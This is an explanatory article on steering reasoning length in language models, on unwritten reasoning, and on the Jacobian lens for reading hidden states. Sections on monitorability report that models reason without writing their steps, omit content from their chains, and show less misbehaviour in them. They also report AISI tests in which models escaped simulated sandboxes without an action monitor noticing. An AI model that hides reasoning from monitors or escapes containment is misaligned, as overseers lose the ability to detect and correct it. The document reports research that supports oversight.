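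They then made a permanent change to the model. An attention layer consists of many heads, each of which fetches its own information and adds its own vector to the residual stream. For each head, Sun and colleagues measured how far its average output on short chains pointed in the short direction. They picked the top 2 per cent of heads and edited the matrix W that produces each one's output:

W ← W(I − v̂v̂ᵀ)

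Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and v̂ is the length direction scaled to unit norm. The edit is an ablation built into the weights, because these heads can no longer write anything along v̂. Replacing v̂ with −v̂ gives the same formula, so the heads can no longer push towards either longer or shorter reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Hardest MATH before | Hardest MATH after | Change in average length |
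|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 90.8% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 91.2% | +3.5% |
| 8 billion | 82.3% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 85.9% | +3.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.2% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 74.9% | −6.7% |

Accuracy on GSM8K rose although average length hardly changed, probably because the edit mainly lengthened chains that had been too short. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 79 to 96 per cent among the shortest 5 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's chains on the hardest MATH problems. That comparison exaggerates the effect because a problem leaves the group when its chain grows, so the two figures cover different problems.

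Like the GPQA-Diamond losses, these results show that the lost reasoning was not all waste, even on grade-school problems. They don't show whether the short chains lacked checks or whole steps of the solution. The direction also affects more than length. The smallest model gained 18 points on elementary multiple-choice questions, and the researchers found that the unedited version had sometimes ignored the options and written its own answer.

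### Turning down hesitation

A more selective approach is to suppress the behaviours that make chains long. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* studies several of them, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on an example. The researchers had GPT-4o label these behaviours in chains for 500 varied tasks. For each behaviour, they averaged the hidden states over the labelled passages and the token just before each one, to include the point where the model turns to that behaviour. They then subtracted the overall average to get a steering vector. They chose the layer where they estimated that adding the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities most, which was usually in the middle of the network.

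On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. The directions for backtracking and uncertainty were moderately similar, which would make sense if a model often expresses doubt before it backtracks. But the experiment measured only the share of tokens that GPT-4o assigned to each behaviour, in responses of at most 1,000 tokens. A drop in backtracking could mean less waste or more uncorrected mistakes, so the results can't rule out any of the three outcomes.

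Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated what reasoning training had added to a model and then removed the parts that produce hesitation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the original model's MLP and trained a small network T, the adapter, to supply the difference:

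MLP_reasoning(x) ≈ MLP_original(x) + T(x)

T has 8,192 features per layer. When a feature is active, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how active it is. Training keeps most features inactive. In the adapter the researchers studied most closely, only one or two features per layer were active on an average token. With adapters of this kind, the model wrote chains as long as the reasoning model's and typically achieved 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy gain from reasoning training.

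The researchers then traced the causes of a single "Wait". The model had correctly found that the sum of two number bases was 70, and "Wait" was its most likely next word. The largest contributions came from a group of features that directly raises the scores of hesitation words and another that is active on formatting tokens in the prompt. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the answer 70, and no adapter feature for verifying it or for doubt. The "Wait" seems to have been more a habit than a response to a suspected mistake. However, the tracing covers only what training added to the MLPs, so it could miss a check done by the original model's components. A habitual "Wait" can also lead to a check that finds a real mistake.

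Removing both groups (5,623 of about 229,000 features) cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect, so general damage to the model probably didn't cause the shorter responses. Accuracy was unchanged on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and AMC23, another school competition, but fell from 26 to 20 per cent on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics sets.

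Accuracy held on three benchmarks, so Hu and colleagues can rule out a large net loss of useful checking there, but they can't rule out that the model did some of the work without writing it down. The six-point loss on AIME fits the idea that hesitation matters most where the first attempt is often wrong, but the set has only 30 problems, so the loss amounts to about two of them. When the researchers suppressed the same features in the real reasoning model, its responses also became shorter and slightly less accurate. They had to use half strength because reversing the features completely made the output incoherent.

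### Adjusting the push as the chain goes on

A constant push treats a hard step in the same way as the fifth recheck of a finished answer. DyCon, which lowers word scores instead of changing hidden states, varies the push. Tu and colleagues convert their estimate of the remaining reasoning into a difficulty d between 0 and 1. If a reflection word such as "wait" scores m above the average for the whole vocabulary, DyCon lowers its score by

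(1 − d) × m when d is below a threshold, and (1 − d) × √m otherwise

If m is 9 and d is 0.2, which is below the threshold, the score falls by 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which nearly rules out the word. If d is 0.8, which is above the threshold, the score falls by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

The next table compares this with a constant push on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
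|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.6% / 1,214 | 92.0% / 3,955 | 50.0% / 13,008 |
| DyCon | 91.1% / 880 | 92.0% / 3,216 | 53.3% / 10,906 |
| Constant push | 89.1% / 798 | 88.4% / 2,735 | 33.3% / 7,738 |

With the constant push, the model solved five fewer of the 30 AIME problems. The constant push also removed far more text, so part of the difference comes from the strength of the push rather than its timing, and a gentler constant push might have done better. Results with NoWait, a method that always suppresses the reflection words, depend heavily on the model. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's accuracy stayed at 73.3 per cent with NoWait, which used fewer tokens than DyCon, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 53.3 per cent.

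DyCon's results on these benchmarks make it unlikely that shortening the reasoning removed much useful checking. They don't rule out that the model missed a few corrections but made up for them by solving other problems, or that it still did some of the work without writing it out.

The quality of a steering vector also depends on the examples used to compute it. An earlier method, SEAL, finds reflection by searching for keywords and subtracts the average hidden state of ordinary steps from that of reflective ones. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) restarted a model ten times from just before each of 541 reflection points found by keyword. On average, the model reflected again only 17 per cent of the time, and 93.3 per cent of the points failed the test for stability. This suggests that most of these points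 contribute little signal to the average, although the original reflections may still have been genuine, since a model that samples its words can reconsider on one run and not on another.

Zhuang and colleagues kept the points where the model reflected in at least eight of the ten restarts and removed four directions that mostly encode the content of the question. Subtracting the resulting vector at paragraph breaks raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8 to 78.4 per cent and cut its average response from 1,547 to 1,008 words. The model reached 73.4 per cent with SEAL and 67.2 per cent when asked to reflect less.

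These gains depend on a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. With a limit of 16,384, Sheng and colleagues measured 82.8 per cent accuracy for the same model without steering. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from finishing within the limit, and the steered model may be less accurate than an unsteered one with a higher limit. The experiment shows that the steered model can reach more answers within a small token budget, but it can't rule out that the model skips checks or does some reasoning without writing it down.

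Steering can also use a different direction for each situation. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with 200 problems. At points where the next word was especially uncertain, they sampled 32 possible next steps and used another language model to judge which ones made progress. They subtracted the average hidden state of the unhelpful steps from that of each helpful step to get a direction, then grouped the directions by the hidden state where each arose. When the model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the system finds the closest group, picks a direction from that group at random and steers until the step ends.

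The strength of the push equals the percentile rank of the uncertainty. The system acts only above the 80th percentile, so the strength varies only between 0.8 and 1, and the system adapts mainly by choosing when to push and in which direction. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 70 to 83 per cent. Of the simplifications tested, ignoring the current state when choosing the direction caused the largest loss. The study measures efficiency by the number of attempts, not tokens per attempt, so these gains don't show whether chains became shorter or bear on the three outcomes.

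### Moving a chain's hidden states into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested whether a hidden state could take the place of most of the written chain. They used two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to film recommendations. For each question, they took these steps:

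1. Have the model reason step by step, and save a late-layer hidden state at every token of the chain.
2. Ask the same question again with an instruction to give only the answer.
3. Replace the hidden state at the last token of this second prompt with one of the saved states, and let the model answer.
4. Label the saved state "recovering" if the answer is correct and "failed" otherwise, and repeat for the other saved states.
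5. Average the recovering states and the failed states, and subtract half of the failed average from the recovering average.
6. Rotate the original hidden state at the end of the second prompt until it points in that direction, keep its length the same, and let the model answer once more.

About 17 per cent of the saved states were recovering for Llama and 28 per cent for Qwen. The rotation worked remarkably well:

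| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Written chain | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct answer with rotation | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |

This method does not yet save computation, because the direction for each question comes from a full chain for that question, and the researchers need the correct answer to decide which states to average. On a true-or-false question, a saved state counts as recovering if it happens to flip the model to the right answer, so the method partly selects for luck. This selection helps explain how the rotation could beat the chain it came from. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task had no such benefit, leaving Llama at 46 per cent and Qwen at 50. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest training a model to predict the right direction from the prompt alone, which would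 remove the need for both the chain and the answer.

The recovering states sometimes do more than carry over the chain's final answer. On one arithmetic question, the direct answer was −40 and the chain ended at 80, both wrong. After the rotation, the model wrote four short lines and reached the correct answer, 48. In such cases, part of the reasoning is therefore visible in the new text.

The experiment doesn't show that the model could have done the rest without writing, because it had already written a full chain before the researchers built the direction. A developer therefore can't infer from a short response that the model needed little computation. The 19 visible tokens can depend on a computation that took about 200 tokens elsewhere, and a single hidden state can carry the results over.

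## How much reasoning goes unwritten, and can it be read?

A developer can learn something about unwritten reasoning without reading any hidden states. A model's opaque serial depth, which is set by its design, limits how many unwritten steps it can take in a row. Tests that forbid written working show how much the model achieves within that limit. Neither shows what the steps are. To find out, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state into a list of words.

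### The limit set by the design

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the depth formula given earlier, reports that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, about six times that of the 36-layer example. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had a depth more than twice the 17,000 figure. Depth has grown little in recent years because developers have mostly extended reasoning by having models write more, which adds almost nothing to depth.

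The count depends on which tokens interrupt an unwritten path. Redwood treats a written token as an interruption only if the model first learned to produce it from material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The developer also must not have added tokens that people can't understand, or changed the model so that it uses its tokens to encode other kinds of data. Models that use abstract chain of thought, for example, write tokens but fail this test, because they reason in new tokens that correspond to no human language. A thousand of these tokens multiply the depth by a thousand, just as feeding hidden states back into the model a thousand times would.

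A garbled chain of ordinary tokens still passes the test. Redwood accepts this because it wants a figure that developers can calculate before training, when nobody knows how clear the chain will be. Depth also stays the same when a developer trains a model to do several written steps in a single pass, because the model makes more use of the layers it has and gains no new ones. Two models of equal depth can therefore differ greatly in how much they reason without writing.

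DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth for its number of layers because it performs long series of very small calculations. Redwood considers this a flaw in how the measure defines depth. Redwood is more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a type of layer that carries a running memory from one token to the next.

OpenAI's chief scientist allowed for a factor of two between Astra and GPT-4. Even that is not trivial, because Redwood estimates that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of growth in ordinary reasoning models.

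### What models can solve without writing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how difficult a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any working, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had managed problems longer than about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

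The difficulty rose almost sevenfold, but Astra's depth probably didn't rise by as much. This is possible because a student's time doesn't measure the number of steps in a solution. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on false starts, while a model that recognises the right method needs only the steps of the solution and can do some of them in parallel. Astra therefore needn't do 40 minutes' worth of human reasoning in its layers to solve such a problem. Still, a correct answer to a problem this difficult no longer implies that the model wrote down how it got there.

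Better prediction of text seems to be one cause. The standard measure of prediction is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here, p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written chain when their base model has a lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also improve reasoning without a written chain.

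Pretraining works by lowering perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid lowering it while making stronger base models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with worse monitorability, and calls for every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. The correlation alone doesn't show that perplexity is the cause, because larger models with more training also tend to have lower perplexity.

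OpenAI also studied how well models can control what their written reasoning contains, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this ability. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could leave its reasoning out may still write it down. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit things unprompted.

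There is some direct evidence that chains of thought are becoming less informative. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Redwood says the cause is unclear but that a deeper architecture could be a significant part of it.

A monitor that can't rely on the chain could check the model's actions instead. AISI tested this by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so about 16 per cent of runs ended in an undetected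 escape (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a model's text and actions both become less informative, its hidden states are the main source of information left for monitors.

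### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, sets out the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in four steps:

1. Take the hidden state h at one layer and one token of a prompt. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would alter the final-layer hidden state at that token or a later one. The results form a matrix called a Jacobian. If adding 0.01 to the second number of h adds 0.02 to the first number of the final state, the entry in row 1, column 2 is 2.
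2. Average these matrices over tokens and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. This gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. To read a new hidden state, multiply it by its layer's J. The result estimates what h would, on average, contribute to the final layer.
4. Score every token in the vocabulary with W, the fixed matrix that the model itself uses to choose its next token, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

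In symbols, where t is the token being read and t′ is the same token or a later one:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

readout(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their order.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and W uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "web". In one context, the later layers add twice the second number to the first, and in another they change nothing. J averages these two effects, so it adds the second number to the first once, turning (1, 2) into (3, 2). Applying W to the result ranks "spider" first, whereas applying W directly to (1, 2) would rank "web" first.

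Averaging the Jacobian across prompts separates what a hidden state represents from what the model does with it in one prompt. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider before it can answer 8. Strengthening the spider part of the hidden state here makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would associate the two. In other prompts, the same part of the hidden state leads to many different words, and its most consistent effect is to make "spider" more likely. When the researchers read Claude's middle layers on this prompt, "spider" was near the top of the list, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

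Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is the dot product of h with one row of the matrix WJ. The J-lens is therefore equivalent to a set of linear probes, one for each token in the vocabulary, and training it doesn't require labelled examples.

It has two older relatives, which differ in what they do to h before scoring:

| Method | Matrix applied to h | Where the matrix comes from |
|---|---|---|
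| Logit lens | None | Assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way |
| Tuned lens | One per layer | Training to match the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | One per layer | Average effect of h on the final layer, now and later |

The logit lens and the J-lens agree closely in the last few layers, where little computation remains. In earlier layers, the logit lens becomes hard to interpret, though the Anthropic researchers still find it useful. According to an outside review of the paper, most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

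The tuned lens has a different problem, which is that it tends to skip ahead to the answer because its training rewards matching the model's output. If a hidden state contains 21 and the model is going to answer 49, the best prediction of the output is 49, even if no layer has computed it yet. The J-lens isn't rewarded for matching the output, so it is better for finding intermediate steps.

### Following a sum through the layers

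The readouts for the earlier sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, come from Claude Opus 4.5's hidden states at the final token of the prompt. Layer numbers run from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway up the network. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, are all absent from the readout in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rise through the ranking together and separate at around layer 71. The number 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

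This is the order that the calculation requires, and separate tests that alter the hidden states gave the same depths. The timing is less precise than it looks, because the researchers read 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart on the scale, so an eight-layer gap is only two readings.

A high rank also doesn't mean the model has computed exactly that number, since 49 is already rising in rank while 21 is still climbing to the top. In another test, the model silently counted the characters in a line of 40. The readout contained "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Anyone searching for a particular result therefore needs to check whether it ranks above similar numbers, not just whether it appears.

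The lens can also reveal a calculation unrelated to the text the model is writing. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" at later layers. Claude did this on request, so the experiment shows that a model can calculate while writing about something else, but not how often it does so without being asked.

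### What the J-space is, and how much it holds

The readout ranks tokens but doesn't say how many of them matter. To estimate that, the researchers rebuild the hidden state from the tokens' directions, the rows of WJ. There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in a hidden state, so they could do this in endless ways. They therefore allow only a few directions, and no negative amounts:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

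v₁ to v_k are the chosen directions, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of all points that such a sum can produce exactly. It isn't a subspace, because adding two of its points may give a point that needs 50 directions. An algorithm searches for the sum closest to h. That sum is the J-space component of h, and the rest of h lies outside the J-space. This method also produces a less repetitive list than the ranking. For example, once "spider" is in the sum, adding "spiders" brings it little closer to h.

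The researchers arrived at the limit of 25 by adding directions until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. Almost no directions passed this test in the first third of the network, but a median of about 25 did in the middle layers.

These directions account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a few dozen concepts at a time and less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The share can be small even for a concept that the lens names. The researchers computed a direction for each of many concepts from the hidden state just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept, and the J-space component typically explained only 6 to 7 per cent of that direction's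 variance. Despite this small share, removing the strongest J-space directions across enough layers reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions to near zero.

The top 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave Claude lists of 80 words and counted how many were among the top 25 tokens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared somewhere in the middle band of layers, but only one or two appeared at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words Claude hadn't read yet. After just the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

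A word in the readout may therefore mean only that the model is representing a related topic. Words can also disappear from the readout quickly. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals were mostly gone after one colour. If intermediate results in a chain of thought are replaced as quickly, a monitor that reads the hidden state only at paragraph breaks could miss many of them.

### The layers where the lens works

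The useful readings come from about layer 38 to layer 92. The lists are mostly noise in earlier layers and show little except the next token in later ones. Within the useful range, the same word often stays at the top for several tokens in a row, as one would expect if the model were tracking a topic or a plan.

The lack of readable words in the first third could mean that the model represents no such concepts there, or that the lens fails to detect them. The researchers looked for a change at layer 38 without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries:

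input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

In the early layers, the hidden state followed the blend, so at α = 0.3 it lay roughly 30 per cent of the way from B to A. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as α passed a threshold. The start of the band therefore coincides with a real change in how the model processes its input. This strengthens the evidence that concepts are absent from the early layers, where the lens finds none, but those layers could still contain concepts that the lens can't read.

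### What a list of words leaves out

The most obvious restriction is that the basic lens has a direction only for concepts that a single token can express. If a model splits numbers into single digits, the lens has no direction for 21, so the readout can't show the first step of the sum as "21". The paper describes extensions for longer words and phrases, but a plan that takes a sentence to state would still be hard to recognise.

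A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related. If a readout contains 21 and 42, the reader can't tell from the list alone that the model doubled 21 to get 42. Here the reader can infer this from the arithmetic in the prompt. In an unfamiliar problem, the same two numbers could be two steps of one method, two rival answers, or a result and a value the model rejected. The order of the layers helps with short sequences, but it doesn't identify the operation.

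The lens can also miss information that the model is using. The researchers gave Claude eleven passages with lines of roughly equal width. When they asked it to continue a passage, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have been tracking line length. Yet the readouts contained essentially no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared, at twenty positions in one passage. The numbers appeared at even more positions when they asked which letter the number begins with, which required the model to use the count in a further step.

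The J-lens therefore seems to detect information mainly when a model is about to report it or reason with it flexibly, and to miss much of what the model does by routine. An empty readout is weak evidence that a model isn't using a piece of information. A monitor looking for unwritten steps would have this problem with any kind of step that a model had practised enough to make automatic.

### Results outside Anthropic

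Outside researchers have reproduced the main kinds of finding on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged the Jacobians over only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, leaving out the first four tokens because their hidden states are unusually large. The small sample shouldn't matter much, since ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000 in the paper's own checks. The researchers also tried the lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well on that model too.

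The Qwen replication also shows how much a readout depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including 什么意思 ("what does it mean"). This token and three similar ones tended to appear in the readout where the type of text was unclear, such as at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared soon after, so the model may have been working out what kind of text it was reading. An English vocabulary has no single token for "what does it mean", so a similar process in another model could go unnoticed. The researchers describe this result as preliminary.

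The J-lens did badly on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. A test on the versions with 124 and 355 million parameters compared how high the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model was about to write. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. In the early layers, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens put it in the top 50. Using five times as many prompts made little difference. Leaving the first 32 tokens out of the average improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far worse than the logit lens's rank.

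Part of this failure comes from the test. The J-lens is meant to show what a hidden state contains before the model has settled on its next word, so a method that correctly shows 21 when the answer will be 49 scores poorly at predicting the output. In Claude, the J-lens also rarely identifies the next token in the early layers. But the GPT-2 test also measured how well each method predicted the next five tokens, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose. The J-lens did worse there too, and in the larger version it fell further behind at the later tokens.

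The two results are compatible. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and a model that small may do little multi-step reasoning within its layers for the J-lens to find. The Qwen replication is the better guide to large current models, but the GPT-2 result shows that developers can't assume the J-lens will work on every transformer. They need to test it first on problems whose intermediate steps they know and that the model can solve without writing those steps out.

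There is less evidence that the lens reveals more than the text does. In a small test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the J-lens scored 0.746 at detecting whether the model had silently followed a hint, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. The outside reviewer who oversaw the Qwen replication considers the lens useful for suggesting what a model might be doing but less useful for confirming it.

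### From short prompts to long chains

Most of the experiments above use a single question, a short passage or a list of 80 words. The researchers also applied the lens to some longer material, including transcripts in which Claude works as an agent. They read hidden states at selected points and compared the words the lens produced with what was happening in the text. This can show that a readout is plausible, but it can't show how many unwritten steps the lens missed, because the actual sequence of steps isn't known.

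When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens readout included two words related to progress, "halfway" and "done", although neither was in the prompt or the output. Unlike a progress probe, the lens needed no labelled chains to find this. But counting to five has a known end, so the example doesn't show whether "halfway" would also appear in the middle of a 10,000-token proof, whose length isn't known in advance.

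Long chains also produce far more readings than anyone could check by hand. Of the 25 layers the researchers read, 14 are in the useful band. A 5,000-token chain would therefore give 70,000 lists, or 1.75 million words in total if each list has 25 words. Another model could search them, but some suspicious words would turn up by chance, and short prompts give little idea of how many.

The lens may also become less accurate as a chain goes on, because J is an average over ordinary text and stays fixed for each layer, while the hidden state for a word can drift, as it did for "attack" in Kharlapenko and colleagues' block puzzles. If the lens showed "pick" or "lift" at that word late in those chains, that would be strong evidence that it can follow a changing meaning. The Qwen replication averaged over prompts of at most 128 tokens, so its J doesn't capture effects further ahead than that.

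The lens may also reveal less when the model writes out its reasoning. With the strongest J-space directions removed, Claude did much better on GSM8K when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the text stores results the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space. If so, many of the words in a readout would repeat the written chain, and a monitor would mainly need to look for important words that never appear in it.

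Researchers could use the lens to run the test that the steering experiments lacked. They would search shortened chains for known intermediate results at the points where those results used to appear, and compare them with similar numbers that play no part in the problem. If the missing results ranked clearly higher, the model would still be computing them without writing them down. If they didn't, the model might have skipped them or the lens might have missed them, so researchers would also need to check that the lens finds the same results in the full chains just before the model writes them.

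The lens may work less well in models that reason by feeding their hidden states back in, because it depends on hidden states staying close to directions for words, and long training on wordless reasoning could weaken that link. Redwood notes that Google DeepMind researchers could often interpret the wordless states in DiffusionGemma, a model that refines its text over several passes. But Redwood doubts that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expects them to become less effective as models grow.

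## What does removing part of a representation show about reasoning?

The J-lens can show that a hidden state contains "spider", but not that the model's answer of 8 depends on "spider". Showing this requires intervening on the hidden state, and different interventions support different conclusions.

### From a removal to a conclusion

An argument from ablation usually has five premises:

1. A subspace appears to hold some kind of information, such as the intermediate results of a calculation.
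2. Researchers remove that subspace from the hidden states while the model runs.
3. One ability gets much worse.
4. Other abilities stay about the same.
5. Removing a matched control, such as a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, does little harm.

The researchers conclude that the model uses the subspace for the ability that got worse. The third premise is weak evidence on its own, because almost any serious damage will make a model worse at hard problems. The fourth is evidence against general damage, but only if the abilities that survived were about as easy to disrupt as the one that got worse. The fifth is evidence against the idea that removing any subspace of that size would have had the same effect.

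Even if all five premises hold, they mainly show that the model needs the subspace. A computer needs its power supply for every calculation, but the power supply holds no intermediate results. Researchers therefore distinguish three claims and test each with a different intervention:

| Claim | Meaning | Intervention | Prediction for the spider question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The model can't do the task without the component | Ablation: remove it | Without "spider", the model no longer answers 8 |
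| Sufficiency | Changing the component is enough to change the answer | Swap: replace its content | With "ant" in place of "spider", the model answers 6 |
| Mediation | Another cause affects the answer through the component | Clamp: change the other cause and hold the component fixed | With "spider" held fixed, changing the rest has no effect |

A successful swap is stronger evidence than a successful ablation because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering 8, but few would make it answer 6.

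### Swapping one concept for another

*Verbalizable Representations* treats a hidden state as a sum of two J-lens directions and a remainder at right angles to both, then exchanges the two amounts:

h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + rest

h′ = b·v_spider + a·v_ant + rest

If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", h′ contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest is unchanged. When the Anthropic researchers made this swap at every token of the question about the animal that spins webs, Claude's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

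They then tried 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, each time swapping that step for a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's most likely output. The success rate was 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a rival explanation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France as a separate step. It could get Paris by combining a general sense of Frenchness with the request for a capital. Swapping France for another country in the model's representations would also change the Frenchness, so the answer would change even if the model took only one step.

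If that were so, swapping France and swapping Paris would work at about the same layers. But in Claude, swapping the intermediate concept (such as France) took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer (such as Paris). Nanda finds this evidence persuasive, although in his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

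*JLence*, an independent reproduction on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, shows why swaps need their own control. Replacing the direction for France with the one for China changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the models gave for France. The same swap should not change answers about Germany. It didn't in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it made Gemma-2-9b give Beijing as Germany's capital, with a probability of 0.72. In Gemma, the direction for France seems to represent something closer to "European country".

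Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of separate steps. The Anthropic researchers had Sonnet 4.5 calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and inserted the number 63 at two different stages. When 63 replaced 42, the model became much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. When 63 replaced 21, the model favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because the model had different operations left to apply. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

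Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and small numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for small numbers. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens's. A failed swap is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

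### Readable information that the model doesn't use

The researchers also used swaps to test whether the same information matters equally for different tasks. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, including one in Spanish, and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After the swap, the model said the Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

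The lens had found the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks. A monitor that reported "Spanish" would have been right about what the hidden states contained, but in half the tasks that content wasn't driving the output.

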